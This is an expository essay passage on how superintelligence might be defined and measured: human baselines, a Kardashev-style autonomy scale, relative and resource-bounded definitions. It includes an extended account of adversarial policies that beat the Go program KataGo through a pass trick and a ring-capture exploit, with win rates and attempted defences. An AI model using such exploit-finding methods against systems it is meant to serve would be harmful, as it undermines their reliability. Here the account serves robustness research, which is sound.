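Suppose people score 40 on some scale without the machine, the machine scores 90 alone, and the two together score 95. The machine is far better than people, but it is not superintelligent by this definition, because people still add five points. If the two together also scored 90, the machine would qualify.

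Sensible human partners can ignore the machine and do the work themselves, so the partnership should score at least about as well as people do without it. A machine that gains nothing from its partners must therefore be at least roughly as good as they are. Genewein and colleagues expect this standard to be higher than their 2010 threshold, and perhaps much higher if people can keep increasing their abilities with ever more powerful AI.

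Still, whether people add anything doesn't show how far the machine exceeds them. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from human help, and neither does a pocket calculator doing long multiplication. If a machine scored 90 and people with exactly the same strengths and weaknesses scored 89, they might add nothing even though the machine is barely better. A machine that explained its work badly would also qualify more easily, because its partners could contribute less.

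Genewein and colleagues reject the definition partly because readers could wrongly take it to mean that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer add any cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the machine to produce things that people find worthwhile. This is mainly an objection to the name. The better reason to prefer the 2010 threshold is that it is based on how well the machine performs, which is what most people mean by superintelligence.

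### The case for a human standard

People want to know whether a machine could do their jobs, outwit them in a negotiation or make discoveries that they could not. Comparing the machine with people addresses these questions more directly than a Legg–Hutter score of 0.7 would, even if someone could calculate that score.

A human standard also makes it harder to hide value judgements. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that any concept of intelligence depends on views about which abilities are desirable, and they criticise proposals for universal intelligence for not examining those views. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, want to test systems on real-world tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. This makes the choice of tasks visible to people who disagree with it.

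The other great advantage of comparing machines with people is that people can take the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose that testers prepare tasks for ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. The testers would keep the tasks private so that no system could have trained on the answers, and an independent third party would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. For each faculty, the testers could then report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

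Testing gets harder at the top of the human range. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The sample may also miss the most gifted people. A random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including someone with a one-in-a-million talent. To show that a machine had reached Level 5, testers would have to seek out champions individually, as IBM did when it matched Deep Blue against Kasparov.

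Nobody can assemble the group in DeepMind's threshold. At best, one could find problems that a real field of similar size has worked on for years without success, and see whether a machine solves them in a fraction of the time. Success would be impressive evidence about those problems, but the definition covers virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence beyond the human level with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem. The group comparison is more informative about what a machine could do to a society full of organisations, but the comparison with individuals is much easier to test.

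### The missing index

The main objection to human standards is that they depend on which people and tasks are used for comparison, and this usually goes unstated. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that there is no "human level", because people differ enormously in their ability to do any given kind of cognitive work. Morris and colleagues had similarly objected that an earlier definition of artificial general intelligence did not specify which tasks or which people it meant.

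Whether a system outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. Imagine a program that drafts legal contracts about as well as a second-year law student. It would beat nearly everyone in the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, adults with at least an upper secondary education, but far fewer of the people Morris and colleagues would choose, since they count only those with the relevant skill.

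Tools also complicate comparisons between AI systems and people. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools, because separating the core model from the rest is becoming impractical. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tests for people usually restrict such tools. If the AI system has a built-in calculator and the person does not have one, it is unclear whether they took the test under the same conditions.

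Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that vague goals and concepts can make claims impossible to refute. For example, if a supposedly superintelligent machine loses to a team of specialists, its developer can reply that the claim was only about individuals, and a critic can insist on a team if the machine beats the best individual. They can keep arguing indefinitely unless they agree on the people, tasks and conditions before the test.

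### A scale that states its conditions

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to fix these conditions in advance. The title refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could extract. The scale runs from AAI-0, for fixed automation, to AAI-4, for full artificial general intelligence, and adds AAI-5 for superintelligence. Chojecki scores systems on ten axes, including planning, memory and economic throughput, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis with a positive weight makes the overall score zero.

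An AAI-5 system has to outperform groups of human experts who are given the same tasks, infrastructure and price caps. The rules for counting resources cover processor time, minutes of human labour and spending on outside services, and they stay the same throughout a leaderboard period. Chojecki warns that otherwise a developer could pass off a bigger budget as greater ability.

For each family of tasks, the system's lead is

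m = (q_A − q_H) / σ,

where q_A is the system's average quality, q_H is the experts' average quality, and σ is the standard error of the difference. Chojecki suggests requiring m to be at least 2. For example, suppose the system leads by an average of 0.05 on 25 tasks, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√25 = 0.02, so m is 2.5 and the system passes.

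This formula measures how certain the lead is, not how large it is. With the same standard deviation and 10,000 tasks, the standard error would shrink to 0.001, so an average lead of only 0.002 would pass, though few people would call that superintelligence. Chojecki is also unclear about how many families the system has to pass in. One condition requires all of them, but a later proof treats 95 per cent as enough.

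AAI-5 includes several further conditions. The system's score must be far above its score at AAI-4, and the system must keep finding useful new tools and revising itself. In at least 80 per cent of the families, its improvement per unit of resources must not slow down. A machine that beat every group of experts at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify. These conditions may be useful for predicting what a system will become, but they have little to do with whether it already outperforms people.

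Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-5 with a finite amount of resources if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the system's lead over the experts grows by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources in every family where that lead is still too small. This directly implies that the lead will eventually reach the required size. The theorem is not evidence that any real system improves this way.

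*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper on the same scale, scores each family by the agent's worst result on any set of tasks for that family, again under fixed resources. This makes it harder to qualify by doing well on one convenient test. The paper also describes AAI-4 as a behavioural analogue of superintelligent performance, so where superintelligence begins is not entirely settled, even on a scale with explicit conditions.

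Identical constraints are harder to set up than they sound. Suppose an expert costs \$100 an hour and the cap is \$50 per task. The expert gets half an hour, while a cheap program might run for days. With a cap of \$5 million, a team of experts could spend 50,000 hours and might easily win. The price cap could therefore decide the result, but Chojecki's definition of AAI-5 does not include a figure for it.

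The definition also allows testers to replace the human experts with the best existing automated systems. This would save a lot of money, but it changes what the result means. If the best automated system is worse than the experts, a machine could reach AAI-5 without outperforming people. If the system is better than the experts, a machine could be far better than any group of people and still fail because another machine is better.

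## Superintelligence as a relation between two agents

Chojecki lets testers compare a system with other machines as well as with people. If any agent can serve as the standard, superintelligence becomes a relation, like being taller than someone, and a claim of superintelligence is incomplete without the other agent's name.

An opponent O can be defined as superintelligent relative to A(t,l), on a class of environments, if A(t,l) cannot beat O in any of them and O reliably beats A(t,l) over the class as a whole. This definition formalises ideas that Schaul and colleagues, Yudkowsky and others have used separately, but none of them proposed it in this form.

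Both requirements are necessary. Without the requirement that O wins somewhere, two players tossing fair coins in matching pennies would each be superintelligent relative to the other, since neither can beat the other. Without the requirement that A never wins, a program that easily beat someone at chess and narrowly lost to the same person at Go could qualify on the class containing both games. Unlike universal intelligence, the definition needs no weights, because if O at least breaks even everywhere and wins somewhere, its average is above break-even however one weights the environments. However, many pairs of agents are not comparable, because each beats the other at something.

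In Braun's matches, Stockfish 13 was not reliably better than the program at either number of searches. With 10,000 searches, the program scored 0.65 and was reliably better than Stockfish, so on chess it was superintelligent relative to Stockfish 13 at 50,000 nodes. Few people would use "superintelligent" for a lead of that size. Anyone who wants "super" to mean far better can require a score of, say, 0.95. That threshold would be arbitrary, but its meaning would be clear because it is a score against a known opponent.

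### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that every agent has an opponent it cannot beat, ∀A ∃O (A cannot beat O), is weaker than the claim that there is an opponent no agent can beat, ∃O ∀A (A cannot beat O). The first can be true when the second is false, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others.

In matching pennies, the pursuer tries to match the evader's bit and the evader tries to avoid a match. If only deterministic programs may play, no program is unbeatable. For every evader, some pursuer can predict its next bit and win every round, and for every pursuer, some evader can predict its bit and play the opposite. Predicting the other player takes time and program length, so their resource bounds determine which of two programs can predict the other.

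The stronger claim is true in some games. A player who tosses fair coins in matching pennies is unbeatable but can't beat anyone either, so being unbeatable is not enough for superintelligence. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is also unbeatable and does win when its opponents make mistakes. The same is true of draughts, which researchers have proved ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play also exists in theory for Go, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can compute it for a game of that size.

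Calling an opponent "superintelligent" without naming an agent or a budget is the stronger claim, because the missing agent could be anyone. The evidence usually shows only that particular agents have lost. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) recounts that Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". In 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, which is stronger than AlphaGo. Lee's remark fairly summarized professionals' results against these programs, but it did not cover ways of playing that nobody had tried.

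Even if "unbeatable" means only "unbeatable by any human", the claim still covers everything a human could learn to do, so Pelrine, who is human, is a counterexample.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky's account compares agents by predictable mistakes instead of matches. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, defines an agent as efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict.

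The definition covers both beliefs and actions. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. A superintelligence might not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if you had good reason to expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too high, it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Share prices are similar in that they are sometimes wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

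An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as any strategy you can think of. If U measures how well its goals are met and π₀ is its policy, then E[U | π₀] ≥ E[U | π₁] for every alternative policy π₁ you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that a machine built to maximise paperclips will follow a plan that yields a million, and you notice a plan that yields two million. If the machine is efficient relative to you, either it won't follow the first plan or you have misjudged one of the plans. You still can't predict that it will choose your plan, since it may know a better one.

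This definition includes an observer. Arbital advises ordinary people to treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to themselves, and to assume that a strange move is a good one. This advice does not apply to a grandmaster with hours to think. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* adds that we cannot find the program's errors "personally and without machine assistance". With a stronger program on their phone, the same player could find many of them. The definition should therefore also specify the observer's time and tools.

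Arbital calls an agent efficient without naming an observer only if the agent is efficient relative to all of humanity in all domains, and describes such an agent as almost surely superintelligent. Corporations fail this test. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to profit from correcting it.

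An agent can be efficient relative to another without beating it. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, are efficient relative to each other, and all their games are draws. The definition leaves open how long the observer may think, whether the observer may read the agent's code or practise against a copy of the agent, and how much computation the agent may use, all of which matter in Go.

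A critic commenting on the entry objects that efficiency is sufficient for many of the problems people worry about in advanced AI but necessary for almost none, because a machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others could cause similar problems. The respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but maintains that one should expect it from a machine with enough cognitive power. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also lists some important properties that do not depend on a comparison with people, such as a machine's knowledge that it runs on hardware that someone can switch off.

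Another commenter tries to prove that any superintelligence must be efficient at everything. The commenter argues that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about and is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so people could never predict an error it had missed. This argument works only if the machine's superiority extends to predicting its own errors. A definition can stipulate that, but a strong record in matches does not establish it.

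### When winning goes round in a circle

Agents can be ranked by who beats whom only if the relation is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This fails in rock, paper, scissors when one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors. By the indexed definition, each agent is superintelligent relative to one of the others, and none is the best.

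Elo ratings cannot describe this situation. By symmetry, all three agents should have the same rating, which predicts that each scores one-half against the others, but every match is completely one-sided.

These policies are very crude, and an agent that watched its opponent for one round could beat all three. Such circles might therefore disappear among skilled players. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that real games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. They tested this by looking for a program that could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, without being good at Go.

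KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights.

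The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary, which found a different weakness. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

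Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. The second adversary, using only 600 visits, won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used a million visits, the adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games. When KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50. In five positions that KataGo had misplayed with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

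The adversary plays badly against almost anyone else. A team member who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, notes that this evidence is weakened by the adversary predicting its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

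The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary. If Go is the only task considered, each is superintelligent relative to the player it beats under the indexed definition. This is a good reason not to infer general ability from beating an opponent at one game, even reliably.

Pelrine, who was on the team, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine stones, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. *Advanced agent properties* had used the example of a superhuman Go player that might beat the best human despite giving them a two-stone handicap.

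KataGo is therefore much better at Go than any human, but it is not efficient relative to a well-informed amateur, who can predict a mistake it will make. Scientific American asked the researchers whether such programs should still be called superhuman. Adam Gleave, one of the project's leaders, said the team now prefers "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, called strong Go programs "superhuman on average", but not in the worst cases.

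Some people doubt that this was a fair contest. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagines querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw in his play, and asks whether you would really be the one who beat him. Another replies that anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer. An indexed definition has to count such preparation as part of the budget, though it does not have to settle who deserves the credit. Training the second adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one high-end processor, or 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Pelrine needed no computer during his games, but he would be unlikely to have found the strategy without that work.

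### Attempts to build a robust Go program

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with these rings. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

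Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already present in later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the results of newly trained adversaries.

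| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The other adversaries all used variants of the ring.

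The transformer experiment tested an explanation proposed by Wu. A group of stones survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. Wu suspects that KataGo's network counts liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and overestimates the group's safety. Wu thought KataGo's type of network would naturally learn this mistake, given that large rings probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. But the transformer passes information around the board differently and has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the type of network is not the cause. They consider self-play training a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the attack.

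Over the nine rounds, with at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. Neither side has produced a program that nobody can beat. For every adversary so far, developers could train a KataGo that beat it, and for every KataGo so far, researchers could train an adversary that won a large share of the games at some level of search. This is the weaker of the two claims about unbeatable opponents, applied to both sides.

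The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits against the version from the ninth round, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks faster and using training methods that aim directly at unexploitable play, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

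### A human who can read the machine's strategy

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022), an early version of *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, also ties the comparison to particular games and a particular human player. The human and the machine play each game twice, swapping roles, and repeat this pair of games any number of times. One outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher for every number of repetitions. A superhuman machine must never be outperformed in this sense.

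Ismail proves that no such machine can exist if the human can read the machine's code and take its strategy as given, always chooses the best response to that strategy, and has a mind that the machine cannot copy or predict.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, and whoever stops gets the larger share. If both players always chose their best response, the player with the last turn would stop, so the other player would stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. A machine that reasoned this way would stop at once and earn very little. In experiments, people usually continue for several turns and earn more, so human experts would judge the machine's play below average, which Ismail's definition rules out. The machine must therefore continue with a reasonable probability.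 But then the human opponent, who knows its strategy, can stop at the most profitable moment and earn more than the machine.

The result depends heavily on what each side is allowed to know. Ismail acknowledges that the machine may be superhuman if the human cannot read its strategy. The theorem also assumes that the machine has finite computing power, while the human can find the best response to any strategy in any game, however much calculation that takes. Under these assumptions, every machine strategy has a reply that outperforms it, provided that somebody can find that reply. Wang and colleagues had a limited version of the same advantage because they had access to KataGo's network, but they had to use computing power for the search.

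The definition also gives odd results in games where both players can gain. Suppose pairs of people usually earn 4 each in a centipede game. A machine earns 10 because it keeps playing on, and its human partner earns 12 by stopping one turn before the machine would have. The machine has done far better than people usually do, but under the definition it is not superhuman because its partner earned more.

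### What an average restores and what it hides

People who favour one universal scale reply that it avoids these circles. It gives each agent a single number, its average score over many environments, and ranking agents by a single number cannot produce a circle. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they describe intelligence as a continuum.

In rock, paper, scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, but averaging scores over a fixed mix of opponents still ranks the three. A win counts as 1, a draw as one-half and a loss as 0. If half of all opponents always play rock, a quarter always play paper and a quarter always play scissors, then always playing paper scores 0.625 on average, always playing rock 0.5 and always playing scissors 0.375.

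But the agent at the bottom still beats the agent at the top in every round. The ranking also depends on the mix of opponents. If half of them play paper instead, a quarter play rock and a quarter play scissors, then scissors moves from last place to first with a score of 0.625, and rock drops to last with 0.375. In universal intelligence, the reference machine determines this mix.

An average is a sensible guide when nobody selects the environment with the agent in mind. If KataGo plays 1,000 strangers and one of them knows the ring strategy, it might win 999 games, and the average describes its prospects well. But an opponent looking for a weakness will use the ring strategy in every game. Universal intelligence includes environments that contain Wang and colleagues' adversary, but any program that reproduces it is surely far longer than 100 bits, so these environments have practically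 no effect on the score.

Genewein and colleagues could fairly answer that KataGo was never a superintelligence, since they exclude systems that excel in only one domain. They also accept that a real system's abilities may be very uneven even if the overall score rises smoothly. Their superintelligence has to excel at many tasks, presumably including finding its own weaknesses. Whether a system that broad would still have flaws like KataGo's is an open question, and the Go results are a reason not to assume that greater skill removes them.

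One could instead rank agents by their worst case. Game theorists measure this as exploitability, the amount the best possible opponent can win from an agent beyond the break-even value. In rock, paper, scissors, the three fixed policies are maximally exploitable, while a player who chooses at random with equal probability is not exploitable at all. This ranking has no circles either, but it hides almost everything the average shows. KataGo and a beginner each lose nearly every game to some opponent, so they would rank close together at the bottom.

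A more useful measure limits the computation available to the opponent. Tseng and colleagues do this with one of their definitions of robustness, which measures how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins. By this standard KataGo is far more robust than a beginner, because any ordinary Go program can beat a beginner without special training.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard used opponents' resources to build a complete scale of intelligence for a game like matching pennies, in which a predictor tries to guess an evader's next bit. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) explains that a predictor scores higher if it learns to predict evaders whose running times grow faster. For example, learning to predict evaders whose computation doubles every round counts for more than learning to predict those whose computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.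 Hibbard proposed one way of measuring this growth, and the paper argues that other ways give other intelligence measures.

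## Superintelligence as performance within fixed resources

Hibbard's scale depends on how much computation the opponents use. On the resource-bounded view, how much the tested agent uses also matters, because intelligence is doing well with limited means. Several older definitions include this idea. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls intelligence the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, and the AI researcher Pei Wang calls it the ability to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) similarly describes general intelligence as a capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization".

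Without a resource limit, very crude methods do extremely well. Someone who knows nothing about locks can open a combination lock by trying every combination. At one try per second, a six-digit lock takes at most 12 days, but a twenty-digit lock could take three trillion years. Yampolskiy (2011) points out that this method, called brute force, is the simplest to discover and program, and gives exact solutions to all the standard hard problems of computer science. It would get full marks on a score that ignores time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that ignoring time makes intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are. AIXI is the extreme case. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), note that a real agent designed to maximise Legg and Hutter's score would compute forever and never act.

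Real brains and computers have to stop early, so their conclusions are often imperfect. In *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, Enßlin (2025) proposes a way to measure how much they achieve. Suppose a key is in one of eight equally likely drawers, so finding it takes three bits of information. If a hurried reasoner narrows the possibilities to two drawers, one bit is still missing, and the achieved gain is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The gain can also be negative. If the reasoner becomes almost certain of the wrong drawer and gives the right one a probability of 1/64, six bits are missing, and the gain is 3 − 6 = −3 bits.

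### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared four answers to the question of what AI researchers should try to build, given that every machine has limits.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. A metalevel rational agent works out which calculations are worth doing before each decision, but this also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

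Russell and Subramanian's own answer, bounded optimality, is to look for the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where V is the expected utility when M runs l. They give the example of chess against grandmasters under tournament rules, on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. The memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result. Nobody knows which one it is. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would know the perfect move in theory, and in practice it would lose on time.

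This example depends on the difference between what is computable and what is feasible. A function from observations to actions is computable if some program eventually produces the right output. Feasibility on a particular machine is a much stronger requirement, because some program must produce the right output on that machine in time for it to be used.

Russell and Subramanian's main illustration is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and sorts them into bins. It has to decide where each letter goes before the next one arrives, or it jams. Suppose it can use three procedures, with these times and average scores from their paper: 2 seconds and 0.2, 5 seconds and 0.5, and 7 seconds and 0.7. If a letter arrives every 8 seconds, the machine should use the third procedure, and if one arrives every 6 seconds, it should use the second. If the next letter arrives at a random moment within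 10 seconds, the third procedure finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time, so its average score falls to 0.21. The second finishes half the time and averages 0.25, so it is the better choice even though the third gives better answers when it finishes.

Resource limits can change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they almost always cooperate.

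Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who supports bounded optimality as the goal of agent design, raises two difficulties with it. First, the definition requires a set of problems that the agent can expect to face, and it isn't obvious how to choose them. Choosing them resembles choosing the weights in universal intelligence. Second, even when the problems are known, finding the best program is usually intractable. Russell and Subramanian could find it for the mail sorter because they had only a few procedures to combine.

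A bounded-optimal program need not be superintelligent. The best possible program for a pocket calculator is still far less capable than a person. Bounded optimality sets a ceiling on performance, since no other program can do better on the same machine. An agent can far outperform others under the same limits only if the others are far below that ceiling.

### Two agents whose curves cross

Suppose agent A scores 0.6 on a set of tasks when it has one second per task, and 0.7 when it has a hundred. Agent B scores 0.3 with one second and 0.9 with a hundred. A might be a program that makes good first guesses but gains little from further search, while B might be slow but thorough.

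Agent A scores twice as high as agent B when each has one second, but B leads by 0.2 when each has 100 seconds. If each agent's score rises linearly with the logarithm of its time, their curves cross at about 16 seconds, where both score 0.66. Neither agent is simply more intelligent than the other, so a comparison between them has to specify a time limit.

One could average the scores under the two limits, but the result depends on how often each limit applies. If a fraction p of the tasks allow one second and the rest allow a hundred, A averages 0.7 − 0.1p and B averages 0.9 − 0.6p, so A is better when p is above 0.4. People who need a program to avoid collisions in traffic would probably choose a higher p than people who need one to prove theorems.

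On Legg and Hutter's scale, these are four separate agents, so the puzzle doesn't arise. Ranked by score on these tasks, they are B with a hundred seconds, A with a hundred, A with one and B with one. The puzzle arises when someone leaves out the time limits and refers only to "A" and "B", as people usually do when they discuss AI systems by name.

A third program could run A for the first second and B for the remaining time. It would score 0.6 after one second and almost 0.9 after a hundred, so it would do at least as well as A at both limits and nearly as well as B at the longer one. But it would have to contain the code of both programs. If that made it too long for a tight length bound, the choice would again be between A and B.

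### Three ways of charging for resources

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", with no mention of resources. His later paper *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) has two measures. Pragmatic general intelligence is an agent's expected success, averaged over goals and environments. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Goertzel doesn't require the weights to favour simple environments, so they can reflect the situations that a particular kind of agent is likely to face. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also adjusts for the computational resources that the agent uses. In simplified form, it is

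Σ w(μ, g) · V(π, μ, g) / Q(π, μ, g),

where w is the weight of goal g in environment μ, V is agent π's success and Q is the amount of computation it used.

If Q is measured in seconds, the crossing-curves example gives the following scores.

| Agent and time | Success | Success divided by seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1 second | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, 1 second | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, 100 seconds | 0.9 | 0.009 |
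| A, 100 seconds | 0.7 | 0.007 |

Both agents lose most of their score by thinking longer, even though their answers improve. A program that guesses randomly in a millionth of a second, with a success of 0.01, would score 10,000. This flaw led Schaul and colleagues to prefer a fixed limit. The ratio of success to time is a reasonable guide when someone has many small tasks and wants to get the most from one computer, but a poor one when there is one important task and plenty of time.

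Orseau and Ring start by combining bounded optimality with Legg and Hutter's average over environments. They consider all programs that use at most a given number of computation steps per cycle and a given number of bits of memory, including the program's own code. These bounds are similar to those of Hutter's AIXItl. A program that doesn't choose an action in time gets a default one. A program may rewrite itself in each cycle, as long as the new version stays within the same limits. The best program is the one with the highest expected utility. Nobody can compute which program this is, but an ordinary computer could run it.

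In this model the agent's computer is separate from the environment, so nothing in the environment can damage or improve the computer. Real computers break down, and people switch them off or upgrade them. Orseau and Ring therefore put the agent's code and memory inside the environment, and then let the environment do the agent's computing. The agent gets as many computation steps as the environment allows, so the definition no longer needs a time bound. It still limits the length of the initial program, and Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits the programmers are willing to use. After the first step, the agent can grow beyond that length.

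They illustrate this with a world made of a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. The programmer fills in a small square of cells, which is the agent. The agent earns utility for as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Other patterns, called gliders, may drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square may have to detect and avoid them. If the agent's calculations take too long, a glider arrives before they finish. Apart from the limit on initial length, this delay is the only penalty for computation. An agent that took over more of the grid for computation would get full credit for whatever that helped it achieve.

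Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that works for any agent, including one that needs hours to act and one that acts in microseconds. The tester can stop the test at any time and get an approximate score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random in one of the environments averages zero.

The test begins with the simplest environments and allows one microsecond for the first. After each environment, the time allowed increases by half, however the agent performed. The complexity level changes in proportion to the agent's average reward. For example, an agent that earns 0.5 at level 8 moves up to level 10, and one that earns −0.5 drops to level 6. The agent never meets the same environment twice, so it can't succeed by remembering answers. Its final score is its average reward over all environments.

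The time limit first exceeds one second in the 36th environment, about three seconds after the test begins. It first exceeds two minutes in the 47th, after about four minutes of testing. A slow agent therefore soon has time to act, but the earlier environments still count toward its score. Suppose a very fast program and a person who needs a second for each action both earn 0.5 in every environment where they have time to act. After 50 environments, or about 21 minutes, the program's score is 0.5, while the person's is 0.15 because the person earned nothing in the first 35.

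Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that speed matters less the longer the test lasts. This is true, but the influence of speed fades extremely slowly because the time limits keep growing. Sixty environments would take about 20 hours and raise the person's score only to about 0.21. A hundred would take roughly 26,000 years. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow a tester who knows something about the agent to start with a longer limit. They also give a second version of the test that counts interaction steps instead of time and ignores the agent's speed.

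Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to prevent several ways of cheating. An agent might fail slightly on a hard environment in order to return to easy ones. This doesn't help, because the level drops far only if the agent earns very negative rewards, which count towards its score. An agent might also act at random until it gets lucky and then do nothing, to protect its good average. To prevent this, they propose to count less of an agent's record the earlier it stops. If it stops after 10 of 100 seconds, only the first tenth of its actions count.

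The three proposals give different results for an agent that moves to a computer ten times as fast. Under Goertzel's measure, its score stays the same if Q counts computation steps and rises tenfold if Q counts seconds. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's timed test, the agent may do better because it can act in environments that were previously too short for it. Under Orseau and Ring's definition, the agent might itself buy the faster computer, and doing so could be part of what makes it intelligent.

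### Speed and intelligence

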